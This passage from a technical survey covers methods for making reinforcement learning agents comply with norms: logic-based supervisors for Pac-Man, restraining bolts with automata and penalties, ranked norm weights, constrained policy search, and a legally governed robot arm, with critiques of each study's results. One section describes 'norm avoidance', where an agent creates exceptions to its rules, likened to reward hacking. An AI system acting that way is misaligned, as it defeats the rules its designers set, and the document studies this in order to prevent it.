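In the last two rows of the table, a violation triggers a permission. When Pac-Man eats its first ghost, the supervisor records this as a fact that persists for the rest of the game, and the fact activates a defeater that blocks the ban, so the number of ghosts eaten no longer equals the number of violations. The all-or-nothing Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts and committed 55 violations, while Pac-Man under the switch norms ate 68 and committed 57.

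Neufeld and colleagues consider these violation rates significantly higher than in the ordinary vegan test. They suggest that the extra points from permitted ghosts taught the agent to enter situations where it could not avoid eating a forbidden one. That is a plausible danger, but a rise from 43 to 55 or 57 in 1,000 games is small enough to be due to chance.

### The same game with weak constraints

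In their 2023 paper, Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with their own encoding of norms as weak constraints in ASP, and kept the rest of the software. Their program forbids moves that could lead to eating a protected ghost, but never forbids every available move. They ran 1,000 games for each set of norms and compared the results with earlier ones for SPINdle:

| Norms | Reasoner | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts per game | Average time (s) |
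|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | SPINdle | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 |
| Vegan | ASP | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 |
| Vegetarian | SPINdle | 94.0% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 | 9.8 |
| Vegetarian | ASP | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 |
| Weak vegan | ASP | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 / 0.043 | 6.7 |

Hatschka and colleagues call their results "ethically preferable" because Pac-Man ate fewer protected ghosts. The evidence is thin. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts against 43 in 1,000 games, a difference that could again be due to chance.

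The vegetarian comparison is weaker still, because the SPINdle figures match the test that Neufeld and colleagues ran over only 100 games. Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in those 100 games, and one in 1,000 games with the other reasoner. In the 1,000-game test with SPINdle, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, won 89.3% of its games and averaged 1,343.8 points. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their vegetarian Pac-Man wins less often because not eating ghosts takes priority over winning, but it does not win less often than Pac-Man did in the longer SPINdle test.

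The speed advantage is clearer, since the ASP version took about a third less time. The "weak vegan" norms also show the effect of priorities. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The ban on eating the blue ghost has priority level 3, above the other two norms at level 2. When Pac-Man could not spare both ghosts, it usually spared the blue one, and in 1,000 games it ate 43 orange ghosts and only 2 blue ones.

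### Trapped by an earlier move

Both versions of the supervisor check one move at a time. A move into an empty corridor complies with the vegan norm, but a few moves later there may be a scared ghost at each end. The violation report will then correctly record that Pac-Man had no compliant move left, but not that Pac-Man could have taken another route earlier.

Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2022 paper. They cite a 2008 proof by Governatori and Rotolo that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing a situation from arising. Their remedy is to add norms that keep Pac-Man out of dangerous places. In the 100-game tests, the vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without such a norm and none with it. With more training, it ate none in 1,000 games with or without the norm, so these tests do not establish how much the norm helps.

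When extra norms forbade the vegan Pac-Man from entering the cells with power pellets, the ghosts never became scared, so Pac-Man ate none of them. However, it won only 13.9% of its games. A broader ban covered the whole area around each power pellet, including food pellets that Pac-Man needs to win, so it lost every game.

Pac-Man could still win in principle under the narrower ban, but it rarely did, partly because the policy did not take the ban into account. The policy still ranked the route through the forbidden cell highest, and when the supervisor removed that move, the next best option was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man could then stay there until a ghost caught it.

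The same problem could affect a car that is forbidden to enter private property. If the supervisor blocks the car only when it reaches the boundary, the car has to turn back, although it could have chosen a permitted road at the start. To plan a permitted route, the agent has to take the norms into account when it learns.

### Turning verdicts into penalties

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore uses the prover during training. The agent learns two sets of Q-values, one for points in the game and one for compliance. The reward for compliance in state s is:

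- −1 for an action a if the prover derives that a is prohibited in s;
- 0 otherwise.

The designer no longer has to work out by hand which actions to penalize. Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected penalty, so their ranking stays the same.

The agent must still combine compliance with points. One method multiplies the compliance Q-value by a sufficiently large weight and adds it to the Q-value for points. The other method, which needs no weight, keeps only the actions with the best compliance value and then picks the one expected to earn the most points.

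Neufeld tested both on a small grid of five cells by three, with one ghost and one power pellet. The norm was a duty to be benevolent. Further rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that the blue ghost counts as a person. After 9,000 training games, both methods produced the same policy, with these results over 1,000 games:

| Training | Supervisor checks moves | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
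|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

With penalties alone, the agent ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The same agent ate only one when the supervisor also filtered its moves, so most of these violations were avoidable. The supervisor alone prevented every violation, but the agent had learned to rely on eating the ghost and won fewer than half of its games. Combining penalties with the supervisor gave the most wins and the highest score. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, likewise concludes from a longer series of experiments that the two techniques work best together.

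### Counting violations

The penalty in this scheme is all or nothing, which causes trouble in two situations. One is a conflict in which one norm is stronger. Suppose a driver must obey the speed limit but ought to exceed it to get a dying child to hospital. The prover derives only the stronger duty, so speeding earns no penalty. Neufeld considers this right when the driver did nothing to bring about the emergency. But an agent that gets itself into a conflict also gets no penalty for violating the weaker norm, so it has no reason to avoid such conflicts in future.

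Contrary-to-duty obligations cause the other problem. The delivery robot, for example, can deliver the parcel, message the recipient or do nothing. It ought to deliver, and if it does not, it ought to send a message. It can take only one action at a time, so the duty to deliver implies that both alternatives are prohibited. The rules against doing two things at once are strict, so they override the duty to send a message. The prover then returns the same verdict on messaging and on doing nothing, so the robot never learns to prefer the message.

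Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, responds by counting the violations each action involves in each state. In the example, delivering the parcel involves none, sending a message involves one and doing nothing involves two, so the robot has a reason to send the message. Counting also handles conflicts between norms and lets the agent weigh a violation now against violations later. However, an unweighted count treats a trivial violation the same as a serious one.

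The 2024 paper also broadens the definition of a violation. Suppose a norm prohibits violating patients' privacy and, under another rule, opening a certain file counts as doing so. The prohibition does not mention files, so the program has to combine the two rules to detect the violation.

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, so Neufeld constructs a "normative filter", a function that supplies the same judgements without calling the prover each time, and reports that it shortens training dramatically. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) offers another response to the limits of checking single moves by defining penalties over whole histories of the agent's behaviour.

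### Pinocchio's advisors

In all these programs, a designer supplies the norms and their exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that automates part of that work. Pinocchio stands for the learning agent, which pursues rewards, and Jiminy Cricket stands for the advisors that supervise it. Each advisor represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police.

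The advisors supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the present situation, and these form a graph in which one argument can attack another. For instance, a badly injured passenger might be an argument against applying a ban on speeding, and an ambulance that could take the passenger might defeat that argument. A symbolic program uses the graph to determine whether the agent has to respect the norm, and a judging component uses the result in training. When stakeholders disagree, a person can still trace which argument prevailed.

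The norms themselves have to be explicit from the start. The system automatically extracts the reasons that make a norm inapplicable or make it apply again. Alcaraz compares the extraction algorithm's accuracy with a standard classifier's on several datasets. The extracted reasons can only be as good as the decisions in the data, so an advisor built from the records of a lenient police force would accept many excuses for speeding.

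A learning agent may also discover that it can bring about an exception itself. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in an unintended way. The all-or-nothing Pac-Man has an incentive to do this, because eating one ghost lifts the ban on eating the rest. Similarly, a taxi that may speed only in an emergency could learn to cause emergencies. Checking each action against the norms in force would not reveal a speeding violation, because the taxi would speed only when the exception applied. Alcaraz proposes a definition of norm avoidance and ways to reduce it during training.

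## Restraining bolts that penalise violations during training

Pac-Man's supervisor checks one move at a time, but some norms concern a sequence of events. For example, a merchant who leaves home might be required to reach the market before sunset. No single step of a long detour violates this norm, and once the sun has set it is too late to comply. An agent can learn such a norm only if its penalties depend on its history as well as its latest move.

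In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the normative restraining bolt, which penalises an agent for violating norms during training. It adapts the restraining bolt, a 2019 technique for safe reinforcement learning by Giuseppe De Giacomo and others, who named it after the device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*.

### From a formula to an automaton

The norms are written in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). A trace is a finite list of steps, together with the statements that are true at each step. LTLf adds operators for time to ordinary propositional logic, including □ ("always"), ♢ ("at some point") and U ("until"). For example:

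- `□¬at_danger` means that the merchant is never in a dangerous area.
- `♢(at_tree ∧ extract)` means that at some point the merchant takes wood from a tree.
- `¬at_market U sundown` means that the sun goes down at some step, and the merchant is not at the market at any step before that.

LTLf cannot express "it is obligatory that", because it only describes what happens. Neufeld and colleagues therefore represent a norm by a formula that is true when the agent violates it. They take this idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in the 1950s analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction.

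A program can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that changes state as each step of the trace comes in. Slightly simplified, the automaton for the sunset norm works like this:

| Current state | Next step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| No duty pending | The merchant is at home in daylight | Duty pending |
| Duty pending | The merchant reaches the market in daylight | No duty pending |
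| Duty pending | The sun is down | Violation |

The learning agent's state then includes the automaton's current state. Two merchants on the same square at dusk are in different states if only one has been to the market, so the agent can learn a different value for each state. Whenever an automaton reaches its violation state, the agent loses a set number of points. The program looks up each change of state in a table, which is much faster than running a theorem prover at every step.

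### Why rewards for compliance go wrong

De Giacomo's version gives the agent extra points when its history satisfies a formula, which causes trouble with conditional norms. The formula for complying with "if β, then α" is `□(β → α)`. It is true as long as β is false, so the agent earns points at every step on which the norm requires nothing. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents went round in circles to collect these points.

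They work through a small example. A merchant gets 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells, but must not take wood from trees. Each step without a violation earns another *r* points. Future points count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step. The merchant starts in an area with bandits and has three options:

- It can leave, collect ore and sell it.
- It can leave, collect both ore and wood, and sell both.
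- It can stay and keep trying to escape, which never works, until it loses 50 points after 15 attempts.

The merchant prefers the first option to the second only if *r* is above 103.1, and prefers it to the third only if *r* is below 60.0, so no reward satisfies both conditions. If the merchant instead loses *r* points for taking wood, staying with the bandits earns nothing, and any penalty above 103.1 produces the right behaviour.

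Contrary-to-duty norms create a second problem for rewards. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives a driving example. A car should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the one behind is too close, the car should slow down to leave more space in front. The merchant has a similar pair of norms. It must keep out of dangerous areas, but if attacked in one, it must hand over its goods and not fight.

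Suppose a designer prevents the stalling by giving rewards only for duties that are in force: 5 points for avoiding a dangerous area, and 120 for handing over the goods in an attack. The second reward has to be large because the merchant loses its goods, which are worth, say, 100 points. The table compares these rewards with penalties of the same size:

| What the merchant does | Total with rewards | Total with penalties |
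|---|---|---|
| Avoids the area | 5 | 0 |
| Enters and hands over its goods | 120 − 100 = 20 | −5 − 100 = −105 |
| Enters and fights | 0 | −5 − 120 = −125 |

With rewards, the merchant does best by walking into an ambush so that it can surrender. The designer could raise the first reward above 20, but the amount needed depends on the value of the goods. If they were worth only 10 points, the first reward would have to exceed 110. With penalties, fulfilling the second duty only avoids a further loss, so the norms never give the merchant a reason to break the first.

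### The formulas and the merchant's routes

Neufeld and colleagues use these formulas, where β is the condition of a norm, α is what it requires and δ is a deadline:

| Norm | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| If β, then α | `♢(β ∧ ¬α)` | Negative |
| After β, keep α true until δ | `♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α))` | Negative |
| Do not take wood | `♢(at_tree ∧ extract)` | −100 |
| Exception: a merchant with no wood may take some | `♢(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood)` | +100 |
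| Keep out of dangerous areas | `♢at_danger` | −5 |
| If attacked there, hand over the goods | `♢(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload)` | −120 |
| After leaving home, reach the market by sunset | `♢(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))` | −50 |

The exception offsets the ban's penalty, so the agent is not penalised overall for taking the first piece of wood. A contrary-to-duty norm does not offset the penalty, which distinguishes it from an exception.

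The two norms about dangerous areas need separate formulas and penalties. If a single formula required the merchant to comply with both, the ban on entering would make the other norm redundant, since a merchant that never enters a dangerous area is never attacked there. One of the SDL encodings of Chisholm's sentences had the same defect.

An automaton must also be reset after it detects a violation. Otherwise a merchant that had entered one dangerous area would have no further reason to avoid the next. For most norms, the automaton returns to its initial state. For a norm that requires something to stay true, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the agent keeps losing points for as long as the violation continues.

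The case studies use a map with trees, rocks, two dangerous areas and a market on the far side. Without norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits. Neufeld and colleagues then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms:

- Under the norms about danger, it had to pass through the first dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It avoided the second, although that route had more resources.
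- Under the ban on taking wood, it used the exception once and took no more.
- Under the sunset norm, it chose a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

These are the right routes, but the paper shows only one route for each set of norms and gives no count of violations over repeated runs. The penalties were also chosen by trial and error.

### Calculating the penalties

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaced the trial and error with a calculation. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent learns separate values for separate goals. Neufeld's 2022 agent had a single value for compliance, but this one treats each norm as a separate goal with its own weight. It rates an action by subtracting the weighted violations it expects from the points it expects.

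The designer ranks the norms and does not have to choose the weights. Before training, a program derives them as follows:

1. Find every policy that would be best under some choice of weights.
2. From these, select the policy that violates the highest-ranked norm least. Break ties by the second norm, and so on down the list.
3. Calculate the smallest weights under which this policy beats all the others.

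Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm. They also prove that if the norms conflict, any policy that is optimal under the calculated weights minimises violations in order of rank. It violates the top norm as little as possible, then the second as little as possible without adding violations of the top one, and so on.

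The guarantee applies only to an optimal policy, which an agent with limited training may not have found. It also depends on the labels being correct. A merchant that mistakes a dangerous area for a safe one will not learn to avoid it.

"Minimises" refers to a discounted count of violations, in which later ones matter less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.7 of a violation today, so the agent would prefer them to one now. Discounting is therefore more suitable for a merchant's profits than for its duties.

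### Conflicts and changes in the norms

To test a conflict, Neufeld and colleagues ranked the sunset norm above the ban on dangerous areas. With the ban alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. With both norms, it went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second and reached the market before sunset.

The program gave the sunset norm a weight of 15.5 and the ban a weight of 57.5, even though the ban ranks lower. The merchant already earns points by reaching the market, so the sunset norm presumably needs little extra weight, while the ban has to outweigh the resources on the dangerous route. Because the weights do not measure how important the norms are, an auditor who wants to know which norm comes first should look at the ranking.

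For the pair of norms about entering dangerous areas and handing over goods, the calculated weights were 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half of the hand-picked weights of 5 and 120, and the merchant behaved as before.

The agent can also suspend a learned norm by setting the norm's weight to zero. In the third test, the permission to take a first piece of wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again. The ban had a weight of 88.1, and the permission added back the same amount. If a designer suspended the ban but not the permission, the merchant would therefore gain 88.1 points for taking wood.

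Suspending a norm may require recalculating the weights, but not repeating the computationally intensive search for policies. However, the agent's estimates are calculated as if it will keep behaving as it did in training, when the norm applied, so its choices after the suspension may no longer be optimal. A completely new norm needs its own training.

The search is the main practical obstacle. In the worst case, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. For the conflict on this small map, calculating the weights took about two and a half hours on one processor core. The search is also a form of value iteration, which normally requires knowing the probability of each action's outcomes, although the agent learns without such a model. Neufeld and colleagues say that the search requires heavy computation and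 that their form of Q-learning, which stores its values in a table, does not suit complex environments.

### A norm as a limit on which policies count

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the norm out of the reward. In their example, a home care robot earns points for finishing its tasks quickly, but people also expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. Such expectations are hard to turn into points, so the robot should instead look for the policy that earns the most points among those that satisfy the norm.

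Their logic is called Expected Act Utilitarianism. In it, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts so as to maximise expected utility. The content of a norm can include a probability, for instance "with a probability of at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm and improves it one state at a time:

1. Calculate the probability of satisfying the norm from each state.
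2. In the current state, discard every action that would bring this probability below the threshold.
3. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value, if that is an improvement.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the policy the algorithm returns satisfies the norm and that no change in a single state would improve it. A better policy that differs in several states may still exist. The algorithm found the best policy on a map with four states, but on one with six it stopped at a policy worth 26.03 points when the best was worth 78.71. Adding random choices helped, but in the test with a hazard the algorithm still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 trials.

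The proof also seems to have a gap. The norm concerns the probability from the starting state, but step 2 compares each state's own probability with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a robot has a 50% chance of getting from the start to a junction, from which it always reaches its goal, so the norm is just satisfied. At the junction, an action with a higher reward that reaches the goal 60% of the time would pass the check. But taking it lowers the probability from the start to 30%, which violates the norm. Checking the starting state again after every change would solve this.

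The method does not yet handle conflicts between norms. It also does not accommodate contrary-to-duty norms, because a policy either satisfies the formula or does not. If the robot may enter a hazard in 15% of cases, the formula does not specify what the robot should do once it has entered one.

### An order over reasons

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to rewards because they hide moral choices. In her example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. Someone has fallen into the river and will drown without help, but the robot might push another person off the bridge as it hurries past. If rescuing and pushing both have point values, the robot's decision depends on which expected total is larger, and nobody has explicitly decided which duty comes first.

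Her agent has explicit rules, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off", and a priority order over them. The rules are defeasible and follow John Horty's logic. When the agent has a duty not to push anyone, it removes actions from its options and continues its delivery with the rest. If it has a duty to rescue someone, it interrupts the delivery and a separately trained rescue policy takes over.

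The agent learns both the rules and their order from a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a program. If the robot waits for the bridge to clear and the judge disagrees, the judge names the duty the robot neglected and the fact that gave rise to that duty. The robot adds the corresponding rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules the robot acted on. Until the agent has learned an order, it resolves conflicts at random. In initial tests, Dargasz's prototype learned rules from such feedback and acted on them.

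The rescue policy still learns from rewards how to reach a drowning person, but rewards no longer determine whether a rescue is worth the risk to someone else.

A fixed ranking gives the same answer whether the risk is 1% or 90%. Dargasz notes, however, that people's intuitions about the bridge example may change with the likelihood of pushing someone off or of arriving in time.

| Method | Where the norms are | How it settles conflicts |
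|---|---|---|
| Ordered restraining bolt | In weighted penalties | By the designer's ranking |
| Constrained policy improvement | In a test that every policy must pass | It does not |
| Reason-based agent | In rules that select or remove actions | By a ranking learned from a judge |

### Whether a penalty turns a duty into a cost

If the penalty is fixed, an agent that maximises points will violate a norm whenever the violation earns more than the penalty deducts. In the example with the bandits, a penalty of 110 keeps the merchant away from the trees. If the market doubled its prices, the penalty would have to exceed 156.3, and a merchant trained on the new prices with the old penalty would take the wood.

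The ordered version handles this better. Its program sets the weights so that the penalty for any avoidable violation outweighs whatever the agent could gain from it on that map. The ranking therefore determines what the agent does, and the weights only convert it into points. But the program chooses the smallest weights that work, so they leave little margin if prices rise, and someone has to notice the change and recalculate them. A rule that removes forbidden actions does not depend on prices.

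Keeping the norm outside the reward does not always stop an agent from trading violations for reward. Under Makarova and Abbas's method, a robot that may enter a hazard in up to 15% of cases will do so in the full 15% if that increases its reward.

A strict ranking can also be too rigid. No number of lower-ranked violations outweighs a higher-ranked one, so the merchant would go through ten dangerous areas to avoid arriving late once. If a designer finds that absurd, weights are a natural way to allow trade-offs between norms.

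A restraining bolt also distinguishes duties from costs by never treating a penalty as compensation for a violation. The compensation operator ⊗, by contrast, counted an agent as compliant if it parked on the pavement and paid the fine. Each norm in a restraining bolt has its own automaton, so a log of the automata's states would show which norm the agent violated and when, even if the agent gained from the violation.

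Penalties do not stop an agent from creating its own exceptions. The merchant may take wood if it has none, so it could dump its wood beside each tree and take more. In the case study, a separate penalty for unloading away from the market discourages this. Alcaraz compares such norm avoidance to adopting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns in order to go outside, as some people did. In his view, an agent should not bring about an exception and then use it unless this was necessary to achieve a legitimate goal. That test depends on what else the agent could have done, which a violation formula cannot express because it describes only what the agent did.

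## A robot arm governed by legal rules

Pac-Man's supervisor received the exact position of every ghost, and the merchant's training program labelled every dangerous area correctly. Outside a game, an agent has to work out from data or perception which of the facts named in its rules are true. This step is called grounding, and if it fails, even correct rules can produce the wrong verdict.

### Overtaking in Queensland

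Traffic rules are hard to ground because their drafters wrote them for people. Rule 140 of Queensland's road rules forbids drivers to overtake a vehicle unless they have a clear view of any approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encode the rule in defeasible deontic logic (DDL), the rule language used for the product-evaluation licence. With shorter names, the encoding is:

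```
r140:    => [F] overtake
r140exc: clear_view, can_overtake_safely => [P] overtake
r140exc > r140
```

`F` stands for a prohibition and `P` for a permission. The prohibition has no conditions, so overtaking is prohibited until the program establishes both facts in the exception. A missing sensor reading therefore leaves the prohibition in place.

The hard part is deciding whether the view is clear and overtaking is safe. For this, Bhuiyan and colleagues wrote 694 SPARQL queries covering Queensland's overtaking rules. The queries search a graph of the car's speed, lane, signals and surroundings, built from driving simulator data sampled every 0.05 seconds. Some results need further calculation, such as working out a safe distance. The program then passes the facts that hold to Turnip, a DDL reasoner, which derives what the car may do.

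One test manoeuvre lasted 11.1 seconds, or 222 of these moments. The car had permission to overtake at all of them except one, 5.9 seconds in, when it failed to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, so the program classified the whole manoeuvre as illegal. A single faulty reading could therefore make the program classify a lawful manoeuvre as illegal. The rules contain no times, so the program judges each moment separately. *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic* (2025) uses a version of the logic that includes time.

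Even simple facts can be encoded incorrectly. In *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023) treat a car as driving on a multi-lane road if its lane number is greater than 1. If the numbering starts at 1, a car in the first lane of a three-lane road fails this test.

The evaluation used 40 manoeuvres, five for each of eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal, and three were close to the threshold. If the safe distance was 10 metres, for example, a gap of 1 or 20 metres would be clear, and a gap of 9 or 11 metres would be borderline. Thirty-two licensed drivers, including eight driving instructors, watched videos of the manoeuvres and made 400 judgements about whether they were legal.

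The drivers agreed with the program about 84% of the time in clear cases and 59% of the time in borderline ones. Bhuiyan and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases were ambiguous, but it also means the experiment cannot show whether the program judges those cases correctly. The drivers were also an unreliable standard, because Bhuiyan and colleagues report that some of them, including instructors, judged a manoeuvre illegal because the car overtook on the left, which can be lawful in Queensland.

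The system does not run in real time, so it could not yet stop a car from overtaking illegally.

### Nine cells and a coloured sign

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses DDL to rule out actions before a robot takes them. A simulated robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one. The direct route crosses the centre cell, cell 4, which is normally off limits.

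A coloured sign changes what the arm is allowed to do. The sign turns yellow after the first step, and the arm must then push the cube into one of two yellow cells to check in. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. If the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. Waldner and colleagues compare the check-in to scanning a key card at a security checkpoint.

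These are the main rules:

```
R2:  cube ⇒O ¬in_cell(4)
R3:  sign(red) ⇒O in_cell(4)
R4:  sign(green) ⇒P in_cell(4)
R5:  sign(yellow) ⇒O in_yellow_cell
R7:  in_yellow_cell, sign(yellow) ⇒ sign(green)
R7b: in_yellow_cell, visited(4), sign(yellow) ⇒ sign(red)
R9:  [P] in_cell(4), [P] ¬in_cell(4) ⇒O ¬moving
R10: cube ⇒O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4)

R4 > R2    R4 > R10    R7b > R7
```

### From a camera image to a push

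The robot does not receive the cube's position, so it has to work it out from a camera image. It chooses each push as follows:

1. A learned world model converts the image into a long list of numbers. Given a possible push, it predicts what the numbers will be afterwards.
2. Two further models, called probes, read the cube's position and the sign's colour from these numbers.
3. The results become facts such as `in_cell(3)` and `sign(yellow)`, from which a DDL reasoner derives the obligations and permissions in force.
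4. The planner builds a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long. It cuts off a branch when a push would put the cube in a forbidden position, according to the world model and the probe.
5. The planner selects the first plan it finds that reaches the goal. If there is none, it selects the plan that ends closest to the goal.
6. The arm carries out only the first push and then starts again with a new image.

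Prohibitions remove branches from the tree, but a duty to go somewhere changes the planner's goal. Under a yellow sign, the goal becomes a yellow cell. Under a duty to leave the centre, it becomes the nearest legal cell.

The sign changes colour according to the cube's true position and history, which come from the simulator rather than the camera. A robot that had to detect its own check-ins would have another source of error.

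### The ban, its exception and the duty to leave

R2 bans the cube from the centre, and R4 makes an exception when the sign is green. R4 also outranks R10, so a cube that enters the centre while the sign is green does not have to leave.

When there is no green sign, R10 bans the cube from the centre and requires the arm to push it out again if it gets in. The rule uses the compensation operator ⊗, so leaving the centre makes up for violating R10, but not for violating R2, which contains the same ban without compensation. If the cube later checks in, the sign still turns red, and Waldner and colleagues count the episode as a violation. In practice, the duty to leave is an ordinary contrary-to-duty obligation.

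### The conflict that stops the arm

When the sign is red, R3 requires the cube to be in the centre and R2 forbids it. Neither rule outranks the other, so DDL derives neither duty. Entering the centre and staying out are then both weakly permitted, as in the park example with unranked vehicle rules. Here the designers rely on the missing ranking. R9 forbids the arm to move when both permissions hold, because together they indicate a conflict.

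Under a green sign, however, the cube may also enter the centre or stay out, and there is no reason to stop. Waldner and colleagues explain that the permissions in R9 arise from obligations. A designer who reused the rule with the ordinary definition of weak permission could produce a robot that stops whenever it has a free choice.

Stopping is a safe default in this task because the sign turns red only when the cube checks in, so the cube is in a legal cell and nothing around it is moving. The law-following agent obeyed the duty to stop at all 1,311 steps where it applied. But no rule changes the sign from red to another colour, so the robot can't finish its task. The stop also works as a punishment for entering the centre earlier.

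The rules would work less well if the sign could turn red while the cube was in the centre. R9 would then keep the cube in the forbidden cell. R10 would not help, because the duty to leave depends on a ban that R3 blocks.

For a car, stopping can be the most dangerous option. Manas and Paschke point out in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* that automated vehicles sometimes need to break a traffic rule to stay safe, such as by crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen tree. A car that stopped on a motorway because two rules conflicted could cause a collision. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the agent is and what is moving around it, and R9 includes neither condition. A designer would need to choose a fallback for each kind of place, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder on a motorway.

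### Results over 400 episodes

Waldner and colleagues ran each agent on eight routes with 50 variations of each. They compared three agents that use the same planner and world model:

- The ungoverned agent, which they call "realistic", ignores the law and takes the best route to the goal.
- The law-following or "social" agent removes illegal pushes from its options.
- The "deviant" agent keeps illegal pushes but adds a cost for each one, equal to 6.7 centimetres of progress towards the goal.

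The law-following agent kept every part of the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times the ungoverned agent's rate. It reached the goal in only 66.2% of episodes, mainly because a violation leads to a red sign, which stops the arm. The ungoverned agent almost always reached the goal.

The deviant agent reached the goal in 95.8% of episodes but kept the cube out of the centre in fewer than half of them. Like an agent with learned penalties, it crosses the centre whenever the benefit of the shortcut outweighs the penalty.

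The law-following agent also responded to the sign. When the cube was outside the centre, the agent moved it in on 7.4% of its decisions if the centre was forbidden and on 53.5% if the sign was green.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per push. The reasoning therefore added little delay, although a traffic code with hundreds of rules might take longer.

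The evidence comes from one simulated task and about a dozen rules. Waldner and colleagues also locked the cube's rotation to simplify the engineering, so the robot never had to work out how the cube was turned. The main comparison is with an agent that ignores the law, so it does not show that the task required DDL. A conventional planner with a no-go zone that the green sign switched off might have done as well, but they did not test one.

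### When the cube is somewhere else

Many of the violations came from grounding errors. The robot mispredicted where a push would leave the cube by 3.1 centimetres on average. A cube in the middle of a cell has only about 2 centimetres of space on each side, so an average error can put its edge over the line. The error was at least 6.7 centimetres for one push in ten, and at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell, for one in a hundred.

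Waldner and colleagues measured the effect with an agent that had the same laws and planner but used the simulator's true positions. It complied in 93% of episodes. They attribute the 28.3-percentage-point difference to learned perception, including errors in reading the cube's current position and in predicting its movement.

Adding a safety margin recovered most of the difference. When the planner treated the cube as extending 4 centimetres further than it did, compliance rose to 88.7%, and the agent also reached the goal more often. The researchers chose 4 centimetres after trying different margins on the same task, and left the choice of the best margin to future work. This margin cannot prevent violations caused by the largest errors.

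Perception errors also triggered duties that should not have applied. The law-following agent's duty to leave the centre took effect 129 times, but 68 of those times the cube was not in the centre, so the agent had to interrupt its task to repair a violation that had not happened. Waldner and colleagues note that no measure of compliance counts these interruptions.

The ban on entering the centre and the duty to leave it may call for different responses to uncertainty. To avoid entering, the robot can cautiously assume that the cube takes up more space than it does. But if it makes the same assumption when deciding whether the cube is already in the centre, it will more often conclude wrongly that the cube is there. A designer could require stronger evidence before the duty to leave takes effect, but the cube might then stay in the centre for longer.

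The false alarms were easy to find because the program logs every legal decision, along with the rule it applied and the facts it used. Waldner and colleagues could compare this log with the simulator's record of where the cube was. An auditor of a physical robot would have the log but not the true positions, so she would need other evidence, such as footage from another camera.

### What counts as entering a cell

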